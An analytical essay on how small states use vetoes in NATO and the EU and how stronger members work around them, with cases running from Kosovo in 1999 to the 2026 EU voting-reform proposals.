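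Some weaker allies do not want more effective vetoes, because these would make the nuclear threat less believable to Russia. Majnemer expects Poland and the Baltic states to worry about this more than Germany or the Netherlands, which are farther from the front. In a survey she cites, most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike, so a German veto could reassure Germans but alarm Poles.

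Canada tried to have both a veto and a fast response. In 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, promised that under a nuclear agreement "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". As prime minister, he obtained a requirement for joint authorisation. But procedures agreed in 1965 let the commander of North America's air defences act without Canada's consent in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on the continent, which was the situation the weapons were meant for.

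### Choosing targets over Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The United States provided about 70% of the aircraft, but all 19 member governments had to support the campaign. The Greek government faced strong public opposition to it, and the German and Italian governments urged restraint.

Before the Kosovo air campaign, the allies had approved only about 50 targets, which they expected to hit within two days, but the bombing lasted 78 days. According to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), allied governments wanted to review individual targets because they feared that civilian deaths would turn the public against the war. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495 (64%) needed approval from a higher level. These reviews often took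 another two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the campaign ended.

In one case, planners who wanted to stop production at an oil refinery submitted several targets there. They received permission to hit only some of them, so the attack did not shut the refinery down. An ally could thus weaken an operation without opposing it, by removing part of the plan.

The higher levels behind the figure of 495 included the US president and defense secretary as well as the North Atlantic Council and individual allies. The GAO does not separate their decisions, so the figure does not measure the allies' influence alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* (1999) suggests a more limited allied veto. As the campaign went on, governments tended to block only sensitive targets assigned to their own pilots. They sometimes asked commanders to withdraw other targets,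 and commanders usually agreed. Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander, reportedly said, "I didn't always defer to those who wanted targets withheld."

France and Britain may have had more say than most allies. *NATO's secret battle*, an online account and weaker evidence than the official studies, reports that President Jacques Chirac received a veto over targets in Montenegro, Serbia's partner in the Yugoslav federation. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted one over targets for American B-52 bombers flying from a British base. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), by the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth, describes how the United States planned many missions by its stealth aircraft separately from NATO's main list.

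Several senior American officers told the GAO that the restrictions had prolonged the war, and some thought it had lasted two or three times as long as necessary. These officers were not neutral, since the restrictions had limited their own authority. The GAO suggests that the restrictions may have helped keep the allies united. NATO may therefore have had to choose between a slower war and one that fewer governments would support.

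The United States chose differently after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies invoked Article 5 for the first time and offered help. The United States accepted some of it but began the war in Afghanistan under its own command.

### Defending Turkey in 2003

France, Germany and Belgium could delay NATO's planning for the defence of Turkey in February 2003 because the Council needed their consent. The United States had requested help for Turkey and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, had also asked the allies to replace some US troops in the Balkans to free those troops for the war with Iraq.

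On 16 February the secretary general, George Robertson, took the question to the Defence Planning Committee. France had no seat there because it had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, so the move removed France's veto but left Germany's and Belgium's in place. Those two countries agreed to the planning after the other allies accepted wording that limited it to Turkey's defence and did not commit NATO to any other operation. NATO then sent surveillance aircraft and air-defence missiles.

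The objectors obtained a delay and a statement of the decision's limits. Allies could not easily use the same route today, because France rejoined the military command in 2009 and NATO abolished the committee in 2010.

Turkey had more effect on the American invasion than the three objectors did. The United States wanted to send about 60,000 troops through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north, and offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March more members of the Turkish parliament voted for the plan than against it, but abstentions left it short of the majority it needed. The US Army had to redirect a division to Kuwait, and the invasion began without the planned northern force.

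Turkey had power over the operation because it controlled territory that the United States wanted to cross. It had not used NATO's consensus rule, and NATO had no part in the operation. Turkey could change the plan but not stop the operation, because the Americans had another way in.

### What Turkey and Hungary got from Sweden

The United States can fight a war without NATO, but it cannot admit a country to the alliance without the agreement of every other ally. Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's membership for well over a year by withholding theirs.

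Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey refused to admit them, accusing both of sheltering terrorists. In a memorandum the three governments signed on 28 June, Sweden and Finland promised to withhold support from a Kurdish militia in Syria and from the movement of the exiled cleric Fethullah Gülen, to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests, and not to embargo arms sales to Turkey.

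The allies issued their invitation the next day. Each ally then had to ratify the agreement admitting the new members, so Turkey could still hold out for more concessions. Sweden lifted its restrictions on arms exports to Turkey, amended its constitution and made participation in a terrorist organisation a crime. But its supreme court blocked the extradition of the journalist Bülent Keneş, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had publicly demanded.

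Turkey let Finland join in April 2023 but kept Sweden waiting. That July, Sweden promised to support Turkey's efforts to join the EU, and President Erdoğan agreed to send Sweden's membership to parliament for ratification, which parliament approved in January 2024. Within days the US government approved the sale of F-16 fighters and upgrades to Turkey, worth about $23 billion. American officials had denied that the sale was a reward for ratification, but members of Congress had made clear they would block it until Turkey ratified Sweden's membership.

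Hungary was the last ally to ratify Sweden's membership, in February 2024. Its government had complained about Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy. Three days before the vote, the Swedish prime minister visited Budapest, and Hungary agreed to buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters. Hungary got much less than Turkey, since it had to pay for the aircraft. Turkey had more to offer the allies, and Hungary was by then the only ally that had not ratified. Sweden joined on 7 March 2024.

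These two vetoes were valuable because both Sweden and the United States wanted something that required a unanimous decision. The vetoes didn't stop closer military cooperation in the meantime. Britain gave Sweden a security assurance in May 2022, and in December 2023 Sweden signed an agreement giving American forces access to 17 military sites. So the United States could get some of the military benefits of Swedish membership without Turkey's consent, though Sweden still lacked the protection of Article 5.

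### How much do allies influence Washington?

An ally may influence American policy without being able to block it. In *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen studied cases including the Korean War, the nuclear test-ban talks and the Cuban missile crisis, and found that the European allies had often influenced American decisions more than their military strength would suggest.

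Risse-Kappen explained this partly by a shared expectation that democratic allies would consult one another before making up their minds. Allied leaders could also point to opposition at home, which made their objections harder to dismiss, and they could work with Americans who agreed with them. In the test-ban talks, for example, the British government supported officials in Washington who wanted a treaty. On Risse-Kappen's reading, concern for the allies' likely fate also affected Kennedy's choices in the missile crisis, though he had notified them of the blockade without consulting them.

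He treats the Suez crisis of 1956 as a breakdown of this relationship. Britain and France kept their plan to attack Egypt secret from the United States, and President Eisenhower used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw. The weaker allies were therefore expected to consult too, and the stronger one could punish them if they didn't.

This kind of influence is hard to prove. A president who does what allies want may have wanted to do it anyway, and records of meetings only partly settle the question. Randall Schweller, a realist, criticises Ikenberry's account of NATO as a form of American self-restraint and points to decisions that went against allies' wishes. President Kennedy adopted a new strategy for fighting in Europe despite their opposition, and President Nixon moved to normalise relations with China without consulting Japan.

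Later research also suggests that formal commitments have limited force. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley looked for conflicts since 1945 that alliances had drawn the United States into and that it might otherwise have avoided. He found only five possible cases, including Bosnia and Kosovo, and considered even those unclear. The United States usually kept enough freedom to limit its commitments.

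The allies keep similar freedom over their own troops. In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman describe how governments restricted where their soldiers could go and what they could do, even after joining a NATO operation. Commanders had to plan around these restrictions. An ally could refuse to carry out its part in American strategy even if it could not change that strategy.

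### Spain, Iran and Greenland

In June 2025 the allies met in The Hague to adopt a target of spending 5% of national income on defence and related needs. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with much less. Because the summit's statement needed consensus, the allies changed "we commit" to "Allies commit", which let Spain argue that the target did not bind every member. The veto spared Spain from signing the original promise, but it did not protect Spain from pressure outside NATO, such as President Trump's subsequent threat to retaliate through trade.

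A few days before that summit, American bombers had flown from the United States and attacked three nuclear sites in Iran. The North Atlantic Council had no decision to make. It also had none in January 2026, when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, or in late February, when the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran. Spain refused to let the United States use bases on its territory for that war, but the Americans moved aircraft elsewhere and the attacks continued.

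Greenland was a harder test, because the stronger ally made demands on a weaker one. The island is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and Trump wanted the United States to own it. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that supported it, then withdrew the threat after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. He renewed his claim at the NATO summit in Turkey in July, and Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, replied that the island was not for sale (ABC News, *Danish PM says Greenland is 'not for sale'*, 2026).

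Denmark could have blocked any NATO statement supporting the American claim, but the United States could also have blocked a NATO decision to defend Denmark. The need for consensus would have kept NATO out of the dispute, which favours the side that is stronger without NATO's help. Article 5 would still have allowed other allies to help Denmark, but without NATO's approval and against its most powerful member.

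The dispute ended with an agreement that the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed on 22 September 2026. *NATO backs US, Denmark deal over Greenland security* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agreement makes the American military presence permanent and allows more bases, but does not transfer ownership. The agreement may also let the United States veto Russian and Chinese investment on the island, which would give the stronger ally a veto over decisions in the weaker one's territory.

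*Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO* (Keyton, 2026) argues that the United States gained little it could not have had by asking, because a 1951 agreement already gave it extensive military access. Denmark kept its sovereignty over Greenland, but the consensus rule was probably not the reason. European resistance, the prospect of a trade war and the damage a seizure would have done to the alliance all gave Washington reasons to settle.

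Some Europeans have since looked to their own military strength for protection. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, calls for a larger European and Canadian military effort in the Arctic. The effort is meant partly to give Europeans more confidence that their neighbours would stand by Denmark, and partly to help protect the United States from Russian and Chinese threats. It would not change the voting rule, but it would make the European allies less dependent on American help and give the United States more to lose by ignoring them.

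## What does unanimity cost, and will smaller states give it up?

Under unanimity, a small EU state can block decisions it opposes, but any of the other 26 governments can block decisions it wants. Whether the state gains when all members give up their vetoes depends on the subject and on how often it expects to be outvoted.

### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule people would choose before they knew what decisions would come up. They weighed two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions that others take against his or her wishes. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise as more people have to agree, most steeply close to unanimity, because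 each person can then hold out for a better deal. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs.

In the EU, a decision that never comes can cost more than the bargaining, so it makes sense to count failures too. With invented figures, a small state might face these costs in one field of policy:

| Rule | Harm from losing votes | Cost of delay and failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 1 | 11 |
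| Qualified majority | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 9 | 9 |

This state prefers a qualified majority. In a field where losing a vote does twice as much harm, the totals become 21, 11 and 9, and the state prefers unanimity. The same government can therefore reasonably want a veto over taxes but majority voting on the environment.

Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as an organisation grows. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of refusing a typical proposal, independently of the others. All six of the EU's founders would accept it 89% of the time (0.98⁶), all 27 present members 58% of the time, and 35 members 49%. The European Commission (2026) warned the European Parliament that a larger Union would run a greater risk of one or a few states blocking decisions. Real objections are not independent, and negotiators can often win over a reluctant government by changing the proposal, so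 the figures show only the direction of the effect.

If a decision needed only 26 of the 27 governments, its chance of passing would rise from 58% to 90%. In this example, most decisions that fail under unanimity fail because of a single objector. Under the 26-vote rule, a state that wanted to block a decision would need only one partner, but it could not be certain of finding one.

### Why members cannot easily leave unanimity behind

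The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) why governments might keep a rule that serves most of them badly. If they fail to agree on a first common policy, each is still free to act alone. But once they have adopted one, it stays in force until they agree to change it, and no government can change it just for itself.

A subsidy might bring one state 5 while costing each of the other 26 members 0.5, or 13 in all. Ending it would produce a net gain of 8, but the state that benefits can veto this. The others could each pay that state 0.2, or 5.2 in all, to agree and still come out ahead. But other governments would then learn that they can get money by objecting.

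Members are trapped because changing the voting rule also requires unanimity, so a government that benefits from its veto can block any attempt to remove it. Scharpf later accepted that he had underestimated the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice, which sometimes moved policy forward when governments were deadlocked. Both institutions have much less power to do this in foreign policy.

### Rules that outvoted states will obey

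*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), by Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, gives a reason to keep unanimity even if it is slow. Voting models usually assume that the losers of a vote will carry out the decision. Maggi and Morelli drop that assumption. In their model, nobody can force a state to comply, so a state complies only if continued cooperation is worth more to it than disobeying now.

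Suppose an outvoted state would lose 5 by complying but expects majority voting to bring it 2 in each later year. If it values each year at 80% of the year before, those future gains are worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 8 today, so it complies. If it values each year at only 60% of the year before, they are worth 3, and it ignores the vote. A group of such states gets little from majority voting and does better with unanimity, which never requires a state to do something it voted against.

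The EU has a court and can fine its members, which helps explain why it can decide most laws by majority. Even so, states do not always obey. In September 2015 a majority of governments voted to share out 120,000 asylum seekers who had arrived in Italy and Greece. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Poland took none. Poland's previous government had supported the plan, but its new one rejected it. The Court ruled in April 2020 that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but the scheme had ended in 2017.

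The Court has very limited powers over foreign policy, so Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity is stronger there. It applies more to joint statements than to economic sanctions. An outvoted government can contradict a joint statement, which makes the statement nearly worthless. But the EU turns sanctions into regulations that companies and national authorities have to follow, and the Court can enforce those.

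### What governments have obtained with their vetoes

There is no official count of vetoes, because governments usually postpone or drop a proposal without a vote if one of them opposes it. Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, has compiled a list from public reports since 2011, and Hungary has by far the most entries. The list can't include proposals that officials never made because they expected a veto.

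The best-known cases involve demands about something else:

| When | Who blocked what | What the blocking state wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Cyprus: sanctions on Belarus | EU action against Turkey | Cyprus gave way after EU leaders issued a warning to Turkey |
| 2020–22 | Bulgaria: membership talks with North Macedonia | Concessions on history, language and minority rights | The EU made a change to North Macedonia's constitution a condition of further progress |
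| June 2022 | Hungary: a package of sanctions on Russia | No sanctions on the head of Russia's Orthodox Church | The others removed him from the list |
| December 2022 | Hungary: a loan to Ukraine and a minimum company tax | EU money for Hungary | A combined settlement |

The settlement of December 2022 shows how such a trade works. Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a 15% minimum tax on large companies. The other governments were deciding how much EU money to withhold from Hungary over corruption, and the Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion. Hungary also needed approval for its €5.8 billion pandemic recovery plan by the end of the year, or it would lose 70% of that money. In a deal on 12 December, Hungary dropped both vetoes, and the others reduced the freeze to €6.3 billion and accepted the plan, though Hungary had to meet further conditions before it could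 draw on the funds.

Euronews's 2023 report that Hungary lifted its vetoes only after the other governments had met its demands in full seems too strong for this case, since most of the money stayed frozen. Those governments also had another justification for reducing the freeze, because Hungary had started some of the anti-corruption reforms they wanted. Hungary therefore gained at most €1.2 billion and timely approval of its plan by using its vetoes. The Hungarian government saw the richer members as using money to change how it ran its country, and the veto as its way of resisting.

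The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until April 2026, blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine during a dispute over the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) argues that Orbán's defeat did not solve the problem, because the treaty lets any government do what he did.

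Cyprus used its veto for a purpose closer to the one reassurance theory describes. It has about a million people, Turkish troops have occupied its north since 1974, and in 2020 Turkish ships were looking for gas in waters it claims. It feared that its partners would not help. By linking Belarus to Turkey, Cyprus used its power to block to demand action. Other governments resent the linking of unrelated subjects more than any other use of the veto, but it may also be one of the most valuable uses for a small state that fears abandonment.

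Vetoes have not prevented the EU from acting against Russia. Its governments unanimously adopted 19 packages of sanctions between February 2022 and October 2025. But the need for unanimity caused delays, led to exemptions, and may have discouraged governments from proposing stronger measures.

### Vetoes over countries that want to join

Bulgaria's dispute with North Macedonia shows that a veto can reassure a member and still allow it to dominate an outsider. Bulgaria is a small EU member, but North Macedonia has less than a third of its population and no EU vote.

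The EU treaty requires unanimity at the start of accession, on the membership application, and at the end, on the terms of entry. *A Europe that Acts* (2026), from the Berlin research institute IEP, traces how governments came to require it for almost everything in between. Applicants negotiate 35 chapters of EU law, now grouped into six clusters, and each step gives every member another chance to object. Hungary used one such chance to keep Ukraine from opening its first cluster. In the Heinrich Böll Stiftung interview *3 Questions on pre-enlargement policy reviews to MEP Thomas Waitz* (2026), Waitz, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, complained that this makes highly technical matters political.

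Unanimity makes sense for the final decision to admit a country, because a new member changes everyone else's share of power. Opening a negotiating cluster has no such effect, so a veto at that stage mainly lets a member extract concessions from a country that badly wants to join. IEP adds that the veto also weakens the EU's influence over applicants, who learn that even substantial reforms may bring them no closer to membership.

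### Eleven governments ask for fewer vetoes

On 1 September 2026, eleven governments wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. They still wanted to seek consensus wherever possible, but argued that consensus should help the EU act, since "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength". Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* lists the signatories as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

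Eleven EU countries proposed five principles, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to obstructive vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). Governments should cooperate sincerely, abstain more often instead of using a veto, and stop linking foreign policy to "substantially unrelated" matters. They should also explore the treaty's existing options for majority voting, and any state that blocks such a move should give "substantiated vital reasons".

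Foreign ministers discussed the subject the next day in Ireland, at an informal meeting where they could not take decisions (Bonini, 2026). Kallas told journalists afterwards that ministers broadly supported the present institutions but wanted to use them better, according to a transcript from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)*). She favoured looking more seriously at abstention, and said member states clearly wanted to keep steering foreign policy.

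Size only partly explains who signed. Austria, Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg signed, though each has about 9 million people or fewer, while Italy and Poland, two of the five largest members, did not. But of the eight members with fewer than 5 million people, only Luxembourg signed.

The members divide more sharply by their Cold War history. Of the eleven that were under communist rule, only Romania signed. It is striking that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not, because Hungary's vetoes had frustrated the firm action they wanted against Russia. Plausibly, they worry that a different majority might someday want to settle with Russia on terms they could not accept. With a veto, they could at least stop the EU from lifting sanctions.

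The governments' positions are also less fixed than the list suggests. In May 2023, nine states founded a group to promote majority voting in foreign policy (Agence Europe, *Nine EU Member States launch 'Group of Friends'*). Denmark, Romania and Sweden had joined by July 2025 (Council of the EU, *QMV in CFSP*, 2025). Italy and Slovenia belonged to the group but did not sign the 2026 letter. Austria signed it but was not on the Council's 2025 list.

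In May 2022, Denmark, Finland, Romania and Sweden were among 13 governments that publicly opposed any early attempt to change the EU treaties. The letter in which they later supported majority voting does not necessarily contradict this, because it relied on options already in the treaties. They may also have concluded from the war in Ukraine that inaction could hurt them more than being outvoted.

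A government's attitude to vetoes also depends on what it has at stake in each field. Luxembourg signed the letter about foreign policy, but in 2019 it opposed a Commission plan to end vetoes over tax, as did Ireland and Malta. Luxembourg's economy depends heavily on investment funds and other financial services, which are sensitive to tax. These choices fit Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning better than a general rule that small states defend vetoes.

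### The case for keeping the veto

Defenders of the veto often point to the differences in size between member states. *Brussels Power Grab?*, an article in The European Conservative, a magazine hostile to closer integration, calls the veto a key safeguard for small countries against larger ones. It also quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who takes the opposing view: "It cannot be that the last one in line always sets the pace."

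In EUalive's *CFSP*, Jan Muś, an analyst of Central and South-Eastern Europe, distinguishes the power to veto from what he calls structural power, which is influence over what governments discuss, which options they regard as realistic and which alliances they form. States with more capital, technology and diplomats have more structural power. A poor state with a small foreign ministry can still stop a decision under unanimity, but under majority voting it has to find allies and offer them something, and it may have little to offer.

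The costs of a common policy can also be very uneven. Muś points out that sanctions hurt a country more if it relies on one energy supplier or one export market. A majority might vote for an embargo that badly hurts one member state but has little effect on most others. Muś thinks carefully designed majority voting could help, and he does not conclude that the EU should keep unanimity everywhere. But he expects political influence to become less equal as vetoes disappear.

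The veto matters most to a state whose interests differ from everyone else's. Such a state will struggle to form a blocking minority and, judging by the Council's voting record, cannot count on the majority to keep negotiating with it.

But a veto can also expose a small state to pressure. In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement at the United Nations criticising China's human-rights record. The Greek government called the statement unhelpful, while critics pointed to Chinese investment in the port of Piraeus. Whatever the reason, an outside power that wants to stop an EU decision needs to persuade only one government, and will probably choose one that depends on it. If Greece could not have blocked the statement alone, China would have had less reason to press Greece, and the Greek government could have blamed the majority for it.

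Unanimity gives large states a veto too, which seems to have helped turn Belgium against the Fouchet Plan in 1961. If a small state wants the EU to defend it, France or Germany may block action, although Hungary has recently objected most often.

### Ways to give up less than the whole veto

Most current proposals would keep some protection for a state that disagrees. They differ in whether that state can still stop the others.

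Constructive abstention already exists in EU foreign policy. A state that abstains with a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and agrees not to obstruct it. The decision fails if the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population. Cyprus, which does not recognise Kosovo, abstained in 2008 when the EU sent a mission of police and judges there. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, abstained in 2022 when the EU paid for weapons for Ukraine.

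Abstaining suits a government that objects to taking part but does not mind if the others go ahead. It works well for missions and military aid, which some members can supply without the rest, but poorly for trade sanctions, since goods could pass through the one country that did not apply them. It also does not stop a government from using its veto to bargain, because abstaining is voluntary.

The emergency brake applies to foreign-policy decisions that the Council takes by qualified majority. A state can stop a vote by declaring that it opposes the decision for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution. If that fails, the Council can vote by qualified majority to refer the matter to the European Council, where the heads of government decide unanimously.

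A determined state therefore keeps its veto. Its prime minister or president has to defend the objection to the other leaders, which should discourage trivial objections and give them a chance to offer a compromise. But nobody rules on whether the stated reasons are vital, and Hungary could have described its oil supply that way. The procedure also relies on embarrassment, which may not bother a leader who wins votes at home by standing up to Brussels.

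Some proposals would replace the veto in accession talks with a qualified majority vote. IEP describes several models as options for discussion. The most ambitious would use an ordinary qualified majority for every step between the first and last decisions. A more cautious one would use it only to open clusters and set the conditions for opening them. For more sensitive steps, IEP also suggests requiring the support of 72% of member states, or 20 of the 27, on the principle that governments should demand a broader majority where they give up more vetoes.

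| Arrangement | Can one state still stop a decision? | What protection remains? |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstention | Yes, by voting against | It need not apply a decision it abstains on |
| Majority voting with an emergency brake | Yes, if it holds out among the leaders | More negotiation, and finally a veto |
| A 72% majority for steps in accession talks | No | Eight states together can block, and admission still needs unanimity |
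| Ordinary qualified majority | No | A blocking minority, if it can find partners |

An emergency brake reassures small states because it preserves the veto, but that also means it would not stop a government like Orbán's from blocking decisions. Requiring a higher majority would stop such a government, but it offers little to a state that fears being the only one opposed. No design fully satisfies both concerns. A state that uses its veto rarely and for serious reasons would lose least by accepting the brake.

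### The small bridge that nobody has crossed

The EU can introduce majority voting without a new treaty by using a passerelle clause. Under the general clause, the heads of government must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must approve by a majority of all its members, and any national parliament can stop the change by objecting within six months.

A separate passerelle clause for foreign policy needs only the unanimous agreement of the heads of government, but it excludes decisions with military or defence implications. This exclusion makes the clause easier for a neutral country such as Austria to support. As of 2023, governments had never used any of the EU's passerelle clauses.

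This is Scharpf's trap in practice, because a state that wants to keep its veto can veto the passerelle. A state that rarely uses its veto may also hesitate, since it would need the others' consent to get it back. Changing the treaties would be harder still. *Beyond confederation* (2025), from the Brussels think tank EPC, describes Eurosceptics blocking reform while federalists worry that new negotiations might undo what they already have. Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai (2026), in *Future of the European Union*, likewise consider treaty change slow and unlikely, and find no consensus among the member states on majority voting.

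In September 2025 Euronews reported that some states had occasionally supported ending the veto on "easy issues", such as statements about human rights, but that the veto remained even for these.

### The October proposals

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission published plans to prepare the EU for new members. It recommended using passerelle clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and tax measures in energy policy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). It also proposed majority voting for intermediate steps in accession talks, such as opening negotiating clusters. These steps would not need a passerelle because the treaty has never required unanimity for them, but governments would still have to agree to give up an established practice.

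The proposals were not legally binding (The New Union Post, *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews*, 2026). Diplomats told Euronews that national governments were unlikely to agree to decide fewer matters by unanimity (*EU Commission throws down the gauntlet to member states*, 2026).

On 15 October, the heads of government took note of the Commission's proposals and agreed that the EU needed internal reforms, but did not change the voting rules. Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026) reported that they also removed from a draft the aim of finishing negotiations with Montenegro, the most advanced applicant, by the end of the year. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach in the leaders' conclusions.

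They made more progress on limiting the rights of future members. France, Germany and the Netherlands were among the states worried that a new member might elect a government that blocks EU policies as Orbán's did, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). The Commission therefore proposed safeguard clauses for future accession treaties, which would let the EU suspend a new member's voting rights in the Council in the most serious cases of backsliding.

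The EU can already suspend any member's votes under Article 7 of its treaty. But all the other heads of government must first agree that the state has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values, so a single ally can protect it. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, argues that the proposed clauses would apply to a much broader range of problems and require much less agreement. In his view, this violates the equality of member states and the equality of citizens that underlies it. Waitz supports safeguards but warns against creating second-class members.

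Existing members can impose such a clause more easily than they can give up their own vetoes. An applicant has no veto to defend, and it needs every member's consent to enter. But the clause would make the applicant's future rights less certain, which a weaker state should worry about before it joins. Ukraine may accept weaker rights anyway, because staying outside leaves it more exposed to Russia. Montenegro, with about 600,000 people, faces less danger but has spent more than a decade negotiating. If both accept, that would be evidence that weaker states sometimes join without the secure rights that earlier members obtained, though they would still have ordinary votes and vetoes unless these were suspended.

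By the end of October, governments had begun negotiating over the safeguard clauses. The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026) reported that Montenegro's talks made the question urgent. The Commission then circulated an informal paper with draft legal wording (The New Union Post, *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work*, 2026).

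## How do stronger members get round a veto?

Changing a voting rule usually requires the consent of the states that benefit from it, so governments facing a veto often work around the rule. They can found a new organisation, sign a separate treaty, find a legal basis that lets a majority decide, or settle the matter informally before a vote.

### Leaving the old agreement behind

From 1948 to 1994, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules of world trade. Its members decided by consensus, so on paper a poor country could block a new agreement as easily as the United States could. Under the "most-favoured-nation" rule, a country that cut a tariff for one member had to cut it for all. Steinberg (2009) explains in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* that the large economies exchanged tariff cuts mainly with one another. Developing countries benefited from those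 cuts while keeping their own markets largely closed.

By the 1980s American and European companies wanted more from developing countries, including patent protection and access to services markets. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, covered both. Most developing countries had previously refused several agreements that the United States and the European Community wanted.

In 1991 the United States and the European Community agreed on a plan their negotiators at first called "the power play". They would withdraw from the 1947 agreement and sign a legally separate one, GATT 1994, with substantively the same content. Withdrawing would end their obligation to give most-favoured-nation treatment to countries that stayed in the old agreement. They would renew it only for countries that accepted every agreement in the package. A developing country could still refuse, but it would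 then belong to a trade agreement without the world's two largest markets.

After the power play, every country could still say no, but a refusal would no longer keep the existing rules in place for everyone. The refusing country would instead lose its guaranteed access to American and European buyers. Governments signed the package in April 1994, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened the following January.

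Steinberg once worked as a lawyer for the US trade representative, and his account emphasises American and European pressure. Developing countries also had other reasons to sign, because the package phased out quotas on their textile exports and made trade rulings harder to ignore. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. In the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This gave weaker countries some protection, because stronger ones could no longer veto rulings against themselves.

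Steinberg (2002) called consensus in the trade system "organized hypocrisy" in *In the Shadow of Law or Power*. He found that governments opened rounds of talks on terms that benefited everyone but closed them through bargaining based on power. He argues that powerful members kept the consensus rule because it helped them learn what other countries wanted, information they could use when setting the agenda.

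Steinberg doubts that anyone could repeat the power play. By 2009 the European Community had preferential trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had them with 15. These agreements contained their own most-favoured-nation guarantees, so those partners would keep their market access even if the Community and the United States left the WTO. This argument doesn't apply to India and Brazil, which led much of the opposition in the next round and had no such agreement with the Community or the United States. But Steinberg also found that developing countries had learned to combine their demands, which made it harder to win them over one at a time with separate concessions. They blocked a range of American and European proposals.

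### A treaty without Britain

In December 2011, during the euro crisis, Germany and France wanted to write stricter budget rules for euro countries into the EU treaties. That required the consent of all 27 members, including Britain, which did not use the euro. At a summit on 8 and 9 December, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked for a guarantee that the changes would not affect Britain's financial services industry. When he did not get it, he refused to agree to an EU treaty (CVCE, 2013).

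The other governments decided to write their own treaty. Herman Van Rompuy, who had chaired the summit, told the European Parliament (2011) four days later that both legal routes inside the EU needed unanimity. He said a separate treaty had not been his first choice or that of most member states. A draft was ready by 16 December, and 25 governments agreed on the final text at the end of January, according to the BBC's *Q&A*. The Czech Republic also stayed out. The treaty, known as the Fiscal Compact, took effect in January 2013.

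The drafters of the Fiscal Compact made sure that no single country could block it, as Britain had blocked the EU treaty change it replaced. The treaty would take effect once 12 of the 17 euro countries had ratified it. When Ireland held a referendum in May 2012, its voters could decide only whether Ireland took part, and if they refused, the country would have lost access to the euro area's new rescue fund. About 60% voted yes. Four years earlier, Irish voters' rejection of the Lisbon Treaty had stopped it for everyone and preserved Ireland's seat on the Commission.

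Cameron said in his *Commons statement on EU Council* that the treaty placed no obligations on Britain and did not have the force of EU law. This was correct, but the original proposal would also have applied the new budget procedures only to euro countries. He had not obtained the guarantee he sought for financial services.

Cameron could still obstruct the others by opposing their plan to have the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice, which belonged to all 27 members, help enforce the treaty. He first resisted this, then accepted it on 30 January while reserving the right to take legal action. Parker and Rigby (2012) reported in the Financial Times that critics accused him of having used a worthless veto. Britain also lost some influence. Charles Grant, director of the Centre for European Reform think tank, called the summit's outcome a disaster for Britain. In *Britain on the edge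 of Europe* (2011), he pointed out that British governments had tried for over 50 years to be present whenever European bodies took decisions.

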